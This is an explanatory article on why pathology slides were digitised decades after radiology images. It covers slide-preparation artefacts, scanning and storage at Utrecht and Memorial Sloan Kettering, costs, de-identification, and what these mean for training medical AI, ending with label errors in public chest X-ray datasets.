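# Why pathology digitised after radiology, and what that means for training medical AI on archived slides

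## How a scan and a tissue slide become digital images

Radiology and pathology are the hospital specialties that consist largely of reading images. A radiologist looks at pictures of the inside of the body, made with X-rays, magnetic fields or ultrasound. A pathologist looks at tissue that another doctor has removed, usually as a thin stained slice on a glass slide under a microscope. This branch of pathology is called histopathology; other branches study loose cells or blood.

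Radiology departments began to give up film in the 1990s, but most pathologists still worked from glass slides in 2020, as Rivenson, de Haan and colleagues (2020) noted in *Emerging Advances to Transform Histopathology Using Virtual Staining*. The timing matters for artificial intelligence because a model learns from whatever image files hospitals have kept, and a slide may not be scanned until decades after the diagnosis.

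### From patient to file: a CT scan

A CT (computed tomography) scanner passes X-rays through a patient's chest from many angles, and a computer calculates a series of cross-sections, or slices, from the measurements. The image consists of numbers from the start, so there is no film to develop or digitise.

The patient's details reach the file just as directly. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* (Clunie, Dennison et al., 2016) describes the usual route. The hospital's record system adds the order to the scanner's worklist, a queue of expected patients. The operator selects the patient's entry, often by scanning the barcode on the patient's wristband, and the scanner copies the name and order number into the file. Nobody retypes them, which removes a major source of errors. The scanner saves the slices in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard format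 for medical images, and sends them to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software that stores and displays them.

### From patient to file: a biopsy

After the scan shows a lump, a doctor takes a small sample of it, called a biopsy, and treatment usually waits for the result. Most pathology tissue comes from living patients. Dammak, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, divide laboratory tissue into biopsies and surgical specimens. Autopsy tissue dominates only in particular fields, such as dementia research, which depends on brain banks. Rosado, Vizcarra and colleagues (2025), in *Digital neuropathology of neurodegenerative disorders*, contrast these banks with cancer biopsies, which laboratories handle to clinical standards.

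A CT scanner images the body, while a pathology slide scanner images tissue that a laboratory has made into a slide. Every step of making the slide can alter the image.

Damage can begin in the operating room, where hot instruments burn the edges of the tissue and forceps crush it. The tissue starts to break down once it loses its blood supply, so staff fix it by putting it in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that links proteins together and halts the decay. Too little fixation distorts the cells, and too much or too little can interfere with later antibody tests.

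Formalin also shrinks tissue, so lengths measured on a slide don't exactly match lengths in the patient. Edizsoy, Mirzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Distal resection margins before and after fixation*, measured the distance from tumour to cut edge in 60 rectal cancer specimens. The mean fell from 4.39 cm before fixation to 3.90 cm after, and the average shrinkage was 13.2%. In two patients, a margin of 1.0 cm in the fresh specimen measured 0.6 cm and 0.3 cm after fixation. The same pathologist took both measurements and knew the first one, and some earlier studies found shrinkage of 40% or more, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Shrinkage also varies by organ. *Shrinkage of Nasal Mucosa and Cartilage During Formalin Fixation* cites figures below 10% for liver and 24% to 36% for lung.

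A small biopsy usually goes into processing whole. A large specimen, such as a length of colon, is too big to put on slides whole, so the pathologist chooses which parts to process. The pathologist may also ink the edges, and the ink shows up in the final image. A technician then replaces the water in the tissue with alcohol, xylene and finally paraffin wax, and sets the tissue in a wax block. The tissue's orientation in the block determines the plane of every slice. If a structure lies at the wrong angle, the slide may show it badly or miss it.

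A technician then uses a microtome, a precision slicer, to cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick from the block. In thicker sections the nuclei overlap and detail is lost, while very thin ones may fall apart. The technician floats each section on warm water and lifts it onto a glass slide, and sometimes the section folds in the process.

At this point the tissue is almost transparent. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink, but the exact shades vary between laboratories and from day to day. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* (2024) measured this variation using test slides with a dye-absorbing film. Dye uptake rose linearly with staining time (a correlation of 0.99), and staining within a single clinical laboratory varied between machines and over five days. Human vision compensates well for such shifts,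 but software has to learn to do so.

The technician then glues a thin cover over the tissue to protect it. Air bubbles can get trapped underneath, and any tissue that sticks out beyond the cover looks dark and blurred.

The scanner then photographs the slide under high magnification in small squares or long strips, and software joins these into a whole slide image. Parts of the image may be out of focus, and a bad join can make a cell appear cut in two. Scanners with the same advertised magnification can also differ in resolution. At 40×, one may record a pixel every 0.25 micrometres and another every 0.5.

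Researchers can separate these effects by changing one step at a time. *EXPOSE* (2026) used sections of the same prostate tissue cut at 1, 2.5 and 10 micrometres. It also included one set stained for 40 minutes in haematoxylin instead of 4 and for 10 minutes in eosin instead of 80 seconds, and one set scanned on two makes of scanner. The tissue and its disease stay nearly the same, so any large difference between the sets of images comes from the laboratory or the scanner.

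Such experiments are possible because the slide survives and can be scanned again. *SCORPION* (2025) used five scanners on 48 slides and took ten regions from each slide, which gave 480 regions with five images apiece. Laboratories also keep the paraffin block, so a technician can cut and stain a new section years later. Rivenson and colleagues point out that this process can use up the sample. The new section also contains slightly different cells, because it comes from the tissue next to the old one.

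Radiology has no real counterpart to the tissue block. A second CT scan shows a body that has changed since the first. An old X-ray film comes closest, since a hospital can digitise it decades later, but nobody can take a new image of the chest as it was then.

Dammak and colleagues point out that a pathologist who finds a fold or a bubble on a slide can usually ask for a new coverslip or a new section, but an AI model gets only the image file. A defect that is a small nuisance in the laboratory can therefore cause the model to fail.

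### How large the files are

A piece of tissue 15 mm by 15 mm, scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, produces an image 60,000 pixels on each side, or 3.6 billion pixels in all. Each pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so the image takes 10.8 gigabytes (GB). Radiology images are grey, with two bytes per pixel, and have far fewer pixels.

| Image | Pixels | Bytes per pixel | Size before compression |
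|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 2,500 × 3,000 | 2 | 15 MB |
| CT series of 500 slices | 512 × 512 per slice | 2 | about 260 MB |
| Slide with 15 × 15 mm of tissue | 60,000 × 60,000 | 3 | 10.8 GB |

The CT slice dimensions match those in *Storage media for computers in radiology* (Dandu, 2008), which also lists digital radiographs that can reach 18 MB. One slide therefore holds as much raw data as about 40 CT series or 720 chest X-rays, and a patient often has several slides. In the extreme case of a brain autopsy for dementia, Rosado and colleagues estimate that the slides take up more than 500 GB, compared with about 0.5 GB for an MRI study of a living brain.

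Compression narrows the gap, since a tenfold reduction shrinks the 10.8 GB slide to roughly 1 GB. Clunie and colleagues use an average of 0.4 GB per compressed slide. They calculate that even at that size, a hospital that makes 1.4 million slides a year would need 560 terabytes to store them, compared with 150 terabytes for all its other medical images.

Savings on this scale require lossy compression, which permanently discards fine detail. According to DICOM's guide to slide imaging, pathologists have found that for most purposes a 15- to 20-fold reduction with JPEG, the format of everyday digital photographs, loses no diagnostic information. That finding applies to human readers, and Clunie and colleagues caution that an image that looks unchanged to a person may still give a different result when software analyses it.

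### PACS, DICOM and the order of events

Before PACS, a radiology department kept its images on film, which was expensive, hard to copy and prone to decay. Digital scanners alone did not solve the problem, because around 1980 hardly anyone except the manufacturer could decode the images from a CT or MRI machine, according to DICOM's *History*. The American College of Radiology and the manufacturers' association formed a committee in 1983 and published their first common standard in 1985. The third version, in 1993, was named DICOM and worked over ordinary computer networks. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header, which is a block of data about the patient, the machine and the examination. The standard also specifies how machines send, search for and retrieve these files.

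Slides did not fit into an ordinary DICOM image, which could have at most about 65,000 rows and columns and 4 GB of uncompressed data. The 15 mm example is within the first limit but exceeds the second, and a slightly wider piece of tissue exceeds both. In the DICOM Standards Committee's *Supplement 145* (2010), the pathology working group avoided these limits by storing a slide as many small tiles at several resolutions, much as an online map does. A viewer loads only the tiles needed for the area and zoom level the pathologist has chosen. If each level has half the resolution of the one below, the extra copies add about a third to the size.

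The dates line up as follows:

- Radiology: DICOM got its name in 1993. In the same year a veterans' hospital in Baltimore moved into a new building with no permanent film store, as AuntMinnie recalled in *Filmless pioneer Siegel describes wish list for next-generation PACS* (2011).
- Pathology: James Bacus built the first commercial slide scanner in 1994, and it took 24 hours per slide. A faster automated system followed in 1999, DICOM's extension to slides in 2010, and the first US approval of a slide system for primary diagnosis in 2017.

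Both changes were gradual. In 2008, Dandu described film as still the most common storage medium in radiology. Pathology has had a DICOM format since 2010 but has not fully adopted it. Rosado and colleagues report that most scanner makers use their own formats, and Blattgerste, Legnar and Weis (2025), in *Digital, DICOM, Diagnostik*, list the poor fit between these formats and PACS among the obstacles to digital pathology. Yousif, Napora and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining and broadening DICOM adoption in digital pathology*, are more optimistic. They cite Michigan Medicine, where radiology and pathology share one PACS, and a test event for which more than 30 vendors and healthcare providers registered. They write as members of the DICOM pathology working group, which includes employees of several vendors. Their examples show that a shared system works, but not how many hospitals have one.

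A common format also cannot supply facts that nobody wrote down. A slide scanner reads the barcode on the slide's label and fetches the patient and specimen details from the laboratory's system. For a slide from last week, this works much like the CT worklist. For a slide from 1985, it depends on what the laboratory recorded then and whether anyone has since linked that record to the slide. The scanner can date the scan, but it cannot measure how many hours the tissue spent in formalin. Provenance is the record of where a specimen, image or label came from and what people did to it.

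### What a model learns from

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In supervised learning, each example comes with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance* (Abels, Pantanowitz and colleagues, 2019) lists several sources for labels in pathology: the original report, a molecular test, the patient's later outcome, or a pathologist who reviews the case specifically for the project. A pathologist can also annotate the image by outlining the tumour. Annotation takes a great deal of work, so many projects use only a slide-level label, which is one diagnosis or grade for the whole slide.

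Slides are too large for most models to process at once, so developers cut them into patches. The 15 mm example yields 3,600 patches of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels each. If the slide's label is "cancer", perhaps only a few dozen patches contain any, and the label doesn't identify which ones. Dammak and colleagues add that the diagnosis in a patient's file may be based on tissue from a different block, in which case the label is wrong for that slide.

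To find out whether a model has learned something general, developers keep back a held-out test set, examples that play no part in training. They often also set aside a validation set, which they use to compare versions of the model while building it. The sets must not overlap, and with slides an overlap is easy to miss. For *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), researchers scanned 323 lung cancer specimens seven times each, using six scanners, one of them at two magnifications, which produced 2,261 images. They kept all the scans of a specimen in the same set. If they had divided the images at random, the same tissue would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a model could have scored well by recognising it. Radiology needs the same precaution for patients who have had several scans.

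In that experiment, a predictor was trained on labels from molecular tests to tell from the image whether the tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene whose mutations guide the choice of lung cancer drugs. Using image features from Phikon, a general pathology model, it reached an AUROC of 0.738 on the held-out test. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Predictions for the same tissue also varied between scanners, with a coefficient of variation (the spread relative to the average) of 0.389. Adding a training objective to counter scanner effects cut this to 0.121 and raised the AUROC to 0.768.

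Most held-out tests would not reveal such a weakness, because few archives hold the same slide from several scanners. If every image comes from one hospital, the training and test slides share its formalin, stains and scanner. External validation, which tests a model on data from institutions that contributed nothing to its training, is the usual way to find out how it performs on slides prepared and scanned elsewhere.

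## Utrecht and Memorial Sloan Kettering: why hospitals were slow to scan slides

The experience of two hospitals that started early suggests that something besides file size slowed pathology's move to digital, although one scanned slide takes up as much space as dozens of CT scans. University Medical Center (UMC) Utrecht, in the Netherlands, has archived scanned slides since 2007. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, in New York, began exploring slide scanning in 2006. Both stored scanned slides in large numbers years before they scanned every new case for diagnosis.

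### Utrecht: scans for the archive, glass for the diagnosis

Utrecht's pathology department bought scanners because it kept losing slides. Stathonikos, Nguyen and van Diest, in *Rocky road to digital diagnostics*, recall that about 8% of the department's archived slides were in the wrong place. A trainee spent about a day each week collecting slides for the oncology meeting, and the hospital had only two microscopes that could project them for a group. Scanning every slide would solve the problems of finding slides and showing them at meetings.

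The laboratory made about 137,000 slides a year with ordinary stains and another 30,000 immunostains, which use antibodies to show particular proteins. Flach, Fransen and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice*, put the capacity of its three scanners at 700 slides a day, roughly what the laboratory produced. Pathologists diagnosed each case from the glass slides. Mortuary assistants, who already filed the slides, then scanned them in batches. They loaded the last batch before going home, and nobody checked the images systematically.

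The department planned to keep every image permanently. It stored about a month's scans on 6 terabytes (TB) of fast disk, because most meetings took place within a month of the diagnosis. It also copied everything to a robotic tape library with room for about 120 TB. Fetching an old slide from tape took a few minutes, and the software displayed the expected wait.

The trouble started when the hospital replaced the tapes with a disk system that the pathology software couldn't read directly. Every request went through a gateway, and requests for older cases often timed out, so pathologists began to use the scans less. The archive had reached almost 350 TB by then. The hospital eventually moved to another disk system, designed for large files from any department, and pathologists began using the scans more again. The large files had caused trouble mainly because the pathology software and the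 storage system were badly connected, and the hospital fixed this while the archive kept growing. At the end of 2015 the archive held about 500 TB and more than 1.2 million slides (Stathonikos, Nguyen and colleagues, *Being fully digital*, 2019), or about 0.4 GB a slide.

A barcode mistake did more damage to the data. Each slide's barcode contained only a number. Immunostained slides had a second barcode for the staining machine, and the two series of numbers eventually overlapped. When a scanner read the wrong barcode, the software attached the image to the wrong case. The problem affected almost 16 months' worth of immunostains, and staff noticed it only when they reviewed the archive before moving it to a new system. The corrections took three person-months. A model trained on those slides before the correction would have learned from images matched to other patients' reports, though the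 images themselves would have looked normal.

### What changed in 2015

By the end of 2014 the laboratory was producing almost 50% more slides than when it bought the scanners. The machines needed several minutes per slide at 20× magnification, and scanning at 40× took too long to be practical. The department also wanted to scan slides before the pathologist saw them, which is much harder than scanning for an archive. Archive scanning can run overnight, but when the pathologist is waiting for the image, slow scanning delays the patient's diagnosis.

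The department therefore asked suppliers for a system that could scan at least 800 slides a day, and 120 an hour at peak times. It chose three fast Hamamatsu scanners, a fourth scanner for large and fluorescent slides, and a PACS from Sectra, which had worked on similar projects in radiology. In a test with real slides, each fast scanner scanned 43 an hour, so the three together only just met the peak requirement.

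The installation took about six months, including the tender. The hospital's ordinary 1-gigabit network needed no changes, and the images loaded well even over Wi-Fi. Stathonikos and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the whole digital operation, including storage, cost less than 3% of the department's yearly budget. For about a year the laboratory delivered both glass slides and scans, and then most of the specialist teams stopped using the glass. Flach and colleagues reported that by 2022 pathologists were completing more than 95% of tissue cases on screen.

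The archive grew to almost 2 petabytes (2,000 TB) over 12 years. For a time the hospital kept a full copy in each of two data centres. It went back to a single copy after the department concluded that losing the old scans would not stop daily diagnosis. This cut the cost by almost half. Stathonikos and colleagues describe the storage that digital pathology needs as "actually quite low end".

### Sloan Kettering: a petabyte a year

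Memorial Sloan Kettering works on a larger scale. In *Integrated digital pathology at scale*, Schüffler, Geneslaw and colleagues (2021) assume a million scans a year at an average of 1 GB per slide, or 1 PB a year. The hospital set aside 9 PB of storage. Scans already filled 3 PB, and the remaining 6 PB was expected to last another six years.

Fast flash storage holds the latest six months of scans, and the system moves older ones to cheaper disks. The team chose the six-month cutoff after looking at three years of use. Of the slides that anyone opened on screen, 79% were first opened within six months of scanning and 91% within a year. Those figures probably exclude most scans, because 3 PB holds about three million slides at 1 GB each, and users had viewed 288,903 in the hospital's own viewer. Much of the archive was unused, and one possible use for it is training AI models.

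The scanners' built-in checks don't always catch blurred areas or missing tissue, so people check too. A technician looks at a small overview picture of every scan for obvious faults. Technicians then check the focus of any Leica scan with a quality score below 90. They open every scan from the Philips machines, and one in ten from the Leica and 3DHistech machines, to make sure the scanner captured all the tissue. Pathologists can also report a bad image and ask for another.

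All this takes staff time, and the amount depends heavily on the machine. *From Implementation to Innovation* (Ardon, 2026) presents a comparison of 16 scanners in which technicians' hands-on work took between 5% and 51% of the total run time. According to *Digital pathology operations at a tertiary cancer center* (Ardon, Klein and colleagues, 2023), buying and maintaining scanners cost the hospital $1.6 million in 2021. That was 31.5% of its digital pathology spending, which implies a total of about $5.1 million. The scanner cost per slide ranged from $0.55 on the busiest machines to $19.53 on the least used. A small hospital that can't keep a scanner busy will be nearer the upper end.

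### Storage or scanning speed?

Flach and colleagues blame pathology's delay on both a lack of fast, affordable scanners and a lack of infrastructure for big files. From 2007, their hospital in Utrecht could store scans of all its slides, but its pathologists didn't switch to reading slides on screen until it had faster scanners in 2015. Storage alone clearly wasn't enough, but the effect of the scanners is hard to isolate because they arrived together with a PACS, better workflow software and the results of several validation studies.

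For *IT challenges don't drown the drum of digital*, Paxton (2007) interviewed pathologists at several US centres. Victor Brodsky of Mount Sinai, in New York, called file size the main technical challenge and thought a single scan could reach 50 GB. Victor Reuter of Sloan Kettering disagreed, saying that memory was not the principal problem and that scanning speed was the one thing money could not yet fix.

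The figures in the same article support Reuter. Storage cost 18 cents per gigabyte, down from $11,540 in 1988. Sloan Kettering handled more than 750,000 slides a year, so at 1 GB per slide, the disks alone for a year's slides would have cost about $135,000. Servers, backups and security would have multiplied that figure, but a hospital could buy all of them. Scanning was harder. John Sinard of Yale said a high-resolution scan took 5 to 20 minutes and that Yale would need ten scanners at $90,000 each. At those speeds, scanning Sloan Kettering's slides would have kept 7 to 29 scanners running nonstop all year.

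Recent costs show a similar pattern, though storage is a substantial expense. In *Implementing digital pathology*, Matias-Guiu, Temprana-Salvador and colleagues (2025) visited eight leading European laboratories and modelled seven years of costs for an average department. Scanners and other hardware made up 44% of the €5.09 million total, software 28%, storage and other IT infrastructure 22%, and extra staff 6%.

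Storage can still stop a particular hospital from scanning. *Digital Pathology Transformation in a Supraregional Germ Cell Tumour Network* describes three English sites that share a digital system. One of them, Milton Keynes University Hospital, had to stop scanning for a time because its server was full and the money for more space hadn't arrived. Utrecht could use a storage system that the whole hospital paid for, but a smaller hospital may have nothing comparable.

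### An extra step with no film to save

Economics better explains why most hospitals still didn't use slide scanners for diagnosis in the years since 2015. Scanner speed can't explain it, because machines fast enough for a busy laboratory were on sale during those years.

When a radiology department went digital, it could stop buying, developing and storing film. A pathology laboratory still has to make and keep glass slides, so scanning them is an extra step with no comparable saving. In *Expectations and Experiences Among Clinical Staff Regarding Implementation of Digital Pathology* (Koefoed-Nielsen, Kidholm and colleagues, 2024), a senior doctor in Denmark said that the images were good but no better than the microscope, and that without software to help with decisions, digital pathology "just becomes an add-on to the normal diagnostics".

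The difference shows up in equipment budgets. *Comparison of the efficiency of digital pathology with the conventional methodology* covers a Spanish laboratory that already owned most of its microscopes. Digital equipment for 2021 to 2025 cost €164,388, compared with €3,750 for the two new microscopes the laboratory would otherwise have needed. The pathologists' workload was 29.2% lower in the digital year, but savings in doctors' time are much harder to put in a budget than savings on film.

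Even in the favourable European model, benefits exceeded costs by only €0.21 million over seven years, and €4.33 million of the €5.29 million in benefits came from handling more cases. A department that saved time but had no extra cases to fill it would lose money. An ordinary hospital might well do worse than the model, because the laboratories studied were leaders in the field and several of the study's authors work for AstraZeneca, which has an interest in digital diagnostics. The review *Digital Pathology* cites an earlier analysis in which Sloan Kettering would break even in 2021, seven years after it started.

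At Utrecht, the average turnaround time fell from 6.16 working days in 2015 to 5.73 in 2016, the first year of digital diagnosis. The improvement was largest for complicated cases, where pathologists order more tests and consult each other. For the two simplest categories, about two-thirds of all cases, the average time rose slightly. Other changes in the laboratory may have contributed, but one would expect this pattern if scanning adds a step to every case and saves time mainly on the difficult ones.

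Scanning also depends on how the laboratory organises its work. Kusano and Shiomi (2026), in *Digital Transformation in Pathology*, point out that laboratories traditionally process tissue in large batches, so scanners stand idle for hours and then hundreds of slides arrive at once. Their hospital in Narita, Japan, which opened in 2020, planned for digital diagnosis from the beginning and uses smaller tissue processors that staff load throughout the day. Because the hospital has always worked this way, it has no earlier figures for comparison, and its success doesn't show how much an older laboratory would gain by reorganising.

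### Screens, file formats and regulation

Pathologists also had doubts about the images. In *Re*, a commentary on interviews with pathologists and radiologists, Evans (2011) noted that pathologists rated digital systems lower than radiologists did. They complained about slow viewing and the loss of the microscope's focus knob, which lets them look through a fold or an uneven patch of tissue. Evans expected these doubts to slow adoption even if cost and regulation were no longer problems.

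At Utrecht, the complaints had a physical basis. Soon after the 2015 system went live, pathologists found it hard to see *Helicobacter* bacteria in stomach biopsies and to count dividing cells. The scanner's lens captured too thick a layer of tissue in each image, which blurred the nuclei. The laboratory began cutting its sections at 3 micrometres instead of 4, and Sectra made the image brightness curve adjustable. In a survey of 23 pathologists and trainees two years later, about three-quarters felt rather or very confident working on screen. Neither age nor experience predicted confidence, which counts against the idea that older doctors were the obstacle, although the sample was small. Doubts remained strongest in children's pathology, blood diseases and brain disease. Image quality therefore explains why some kinds of slide stayed on glass, but not the delay across the whole field, since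 the same department moved more than 95% of its cases to the screen.

Proprietary file formats made digitisation harder but did not prevent it. Utrecht required its suppliers to support DICOM, but the scanners could only produce it by converting each finished file, which created a queue. If a scanner failed to read a barcode, the conversion failed too. The PACS also lacked some DICOM functions for slides, so an imported slide could lose its most detailed layer. The department cut the trial back to one scanner, stored most new slides in Hamamatsu's own format, and went digital anyway. The format problem has outlasted the slow adoption it is supposed to explain. In June 2026, Ardon still described laboratories with several makes of scanner as having little or no interoperability. The problem matters more for combining slides from several hospitals than for digitising a single one.

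Regulation explains part of the gap between countries. *The Pathologist's Making the Move to 100 Percent Digital (2015)* described a Dutch laboratory, LabPON, that had digitised all its tissue work two years before the first US approval in 2017. Utrecht also switched in 2015. Sloan Kettering began routinely scanning slides before diagnosis only in 2020, the year New York State provisionally approved its home-made viewer during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US rules may well have delayed Sloan Kettering by several years, but they can't explain why Utrecht waited from 2007 to 2015, or why most US hospitals kept using glass long after the approval. Esther Abels, a regulatory specialist whom Paxton (2023) interviewed, attributed Europe's lead partly to rules that let hospitals combine scanners, viewers and displays from different makers.

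### How the infrastructure selects the training data

These practical decisions also determine which slides an AI developer can use. Sloan Kettering digitises its archived slides with nine scanners at an off-site store. The scanners take only slides with a machine-readable barcode, which links each image to its case. Slides from before 2012 have no barcode, and in 2021 the hospital was not scanning them. A dataset built from that programme in 2021 would have had at most nine years of follow-up for any patient. It would have contained no examples for training a model to predict whether a cancer returns after ten or fifteen years, although the hospital still had the older slides.

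Newer slides were selected differently. Before 2020, the hospital mostly scanned slides after diagnosis, and only those that pathologists had marked as worth scanning. Ardon and colleagues call these slides "representative", and they suit a colleague looking up an old case. A training set drawn from them would probably contain too few of the dull, ambiguous or badly prepared slides that are common in routine work. Scanning every case before diagnosis removes this bias.

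Utrecht scanned nearly everything, but the images in its archive changed in 2015. Earlier images came from Aperio scanners at 20× and mostly show thicker sections, while later ones came from Hamamatsu scanners at 40× and show thinner sections. A model could learn to tell the two periods apart by appearance. If the mix of patients or the grading rules changed over the same years, the model could use the period as a shortcut to predict the label. Loose-cell samples are missing from both periods because they need scans at several depths of focus. None of the eight European laboratories had digitised them either.

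A hospital can also diagnose on screen and keep no images. Shean and Rets (2025), in *Digital Pathology in Hematopathology*, explain that storing the glass already satisfies current US rules, so a laboratory may delete its scans after the diagnosis or keep only the most important ones. In its *Best Practice Recommendations for the Implementation of a Digital Pathology Workflow*, the European Society of Digital and Integrative Pathology cites advice to keep glass for at least ten years but reports finding no firm rule for scans. Genzyme Genetics, a large US laboratory, told Paxton in 2007 that it planned to overwrite its images a set number of days after the pathologist first opened them. Deleting scans is safe for patients because the glass survives, but it means that growth in digital diagnosis doesn't automatically give AI developers a growing archive.

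### From patient to image, and back again

To be useful for training, an image must lead back to the right patient and report. At Sloan Kettering the link runs through a chain of identifiers:

| Identifier | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Medical record number | The patient |
| Accession number | One case, with a letter for the type of specimen and the year; a patient may have several |
| Part number | The place in the organ that the tissue came from |
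| Block number | The paraffin block |
| Slide barcode | The glass slide |
| Image ID | One scan of the slide; a second scan gets a new ID |
| File path | Where the image file is stored |

An error at any level breaks the connection, as happened with barcodes at Utrecht. Slides that other hospitals send for a second opinion are a particular risk because they already have a barcode. Utrecht's scanners sometimes read that barcode and misfiled the slide. Sloan Kettering adds its own label, and if a scanner can't tell the two barcodes apart, staff cover the old one with ink or a sticker.

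Most of these identifiers can reveal who the patient is, so the hospital has to remove them before it shares anything. Schüffler and colleagues list four places where a slide file may hold a patient's identity:

- a photograph of the slide's label, which shows the barcode and the patient's name
- an overview photograph of the whole slide, which may include part of the label
- text stored in the file, such as the case number and the date of the scan
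- the detailed tissue image itself, if the label was so close to the tissue that the scanner captured both

Software overwrites the label photograph, the overview and the text, and the hospital needs a separate method for each scanner maker's file format. The software also checks the tissue image for dark areas that could be part of a label and drops the entire slide if it finds one. This protects patients well, but every false alarm removes a usable slide from the dataset.

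A service called HoBBIT (Honest Broker for BioInformatics Technology) carries out this work. An honest broker is a go-between that can see patients' identities but removes them before passing data to researchers. HoBBIT connects the image store, the pathology reports and the hospital's consent records. Once an ethics board approves a project, the service finds suitable cases, leaves out patients whose consent doesn't cover the research, and copies the images. It replaces the patient, case and image numbers with new ones, removes names, dates and case numbers from the reports, and shortens other dates to the year. Researchers used the service to build models that detect prostate cancer, a common skin cancer and the spread of breast cancer.

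The replacement numbers still show which images come from the same patient, so a developer can avoid putting one patient's images in both the training and test sets. But because the dates are shortened to the year, the developer can't check whether a model's errors cluster in one week of bad staining. HoBBIT keeps the key that links the old numbers to the new, so the hospital could trace those slides, but an outside auditor would need the hospital's help.

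### How many hospitals have gone digital

The change is recent. In 2019, 16 of the 45 pathology laboratories in the Netherlands owned a slide scanner, and few used one for primary diagnosis. Denmark's first regional programme started at the end of 2020. In October 2023, the research firm DeciBio estimated that about 10% of US academic medical centres and fewer than 1% of community hospitals routinely made diagnoses from scans, according to Paxton. The firm noted that hospitals define "all digital" differently, and that many that own scanners use them only for difficult cases.

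More recent figures cover only particular groups of hospitals. The European departments in the 2025 cost model digitised 81.4% of their cases on average, ranging from 44.5% to 100%. These departments are among the most advanced in the UK, Germany, France, Spain and Italy, so the national averages are almost certainly lower. In Japan, the five hospitals in Kusano and Shiomi's network handled about 28,600 tissue specimens in 2025, after all five had adopted digital pathology.

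*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) describes steady growth at US community hospitals as well as academic centres, but gives no percentage. More cautiously, Kusano and Shiomi (September 2026) find that many institutions have digitised only partly, and scan selected slides or use the images mainly for conferences.

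## Chest X-ray collections: what went wrong with radiology's training data

Hospitals already had digital radiology archives, so they could release very large X-ray datasets soon after researchers began training deep neural networks on medical images in the 2010s. The chest X-ray datasets are the best studied, because researchers have spent almost ten years looking for faults in them.

### A hundred thousand images from one search

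*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these datasets, built at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The hospital's PACS held X-rays and written reports going back to 1992. The team searched it for eight common findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and retrieved the reports and their images. The images were already digital, so the team did not have to find, clean or scan any films. The dataset contained 108,948 images from 32,717 patients. Later that year the team released an expanded version, ChestX-ray14, with 14 findings.

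Two larger US datasets followed in 2019: CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) and MIMIC-CXR (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). A Spanish hospital supplied a fourth, PadChest.

| Dataset | Source | Period | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 |
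| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 |

Labels were harder to obtain. People without medical training can't read X-rays, and radiologists would have needed years to reread so many. All four teams therefore used software to extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote for patient care, although the PadChest team also checked 27% by hand. For ChestX-ray8, a radiologist marked the location of disease on only 983 images.

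### How "without infiltrate" became "infiltration"

One report that Wang and colleagues print describes a stable 2.2 cm nodule in the left lung, then says that "the lungs are clear without infiltrate or effusion". An infiltrate is a hazy patch in the lung, and an effusion is fluid around the lung.

The software first picked out every finding the report mentioned, then applied hand-written grammar rules to delete those the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. In this sentence the rules deleted the effusion but kept the infiltrate, although the same "without" applied to both. The image entered the dataset labelled "Nodule" and "Infiltration", so any model trained on it was given a lung without an infiltrate as an example of infiltration.

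The software behind CheXpert makes similar mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report that concludes "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The software labelled the image "Pneumonia", but two radiologists who checked the image for the study found no abnormality.

Wang and colleagues tested their software on 2,435 reports from another collection, for which human annotators had already listed the findings. About 90% of the labels it assigned were correct. The test measured how accurately the software extracted findings from reports, not whether the labels matched the images.

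In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) visually examined 50 images for each ChestX-ray14 label. Oakden-Rayner scored them twice, first leniently, accepting any label that was at all plausible, and then by a stricter standard closer to normal clinical practice.

| Label | Correct against reports (Wang and colleagues) | Correct against images, lenient (Oakden-Rayner) | Correct against images, strict (Oakden-Rayner) |
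|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Infiltration | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the reports came from a different collection and only one person read the images. Still, Oakden-Rayner's explanation for the gap is convincing. Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question and often leave out what that doctor already knows. Sometimes they write only that nothing has changed. Even perfect labelling software would then label an abnormal image as normal. Omissions don't explain the opposite error, where the heart is labelled as enlarged but looks normal. In those cases the first radiologist may have known more about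 the patient, or the two radiologists may have disagreed.

The "Emphysema" label was usually wrong because the word can mean either a lung disease or air trapped under the skin, which doctors call subcutaneous emphysema. Of the images with this label, 86% showed air under the skin instead of the lung disease.

### Chest drains as a shortcut

Pneumothorax has the most accurate labels in the table, but Oakden-Rayner saw chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition by letting the air out, in 80% of the positive images. In many of those, the lung no longer looked collapsed. Among the positive images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

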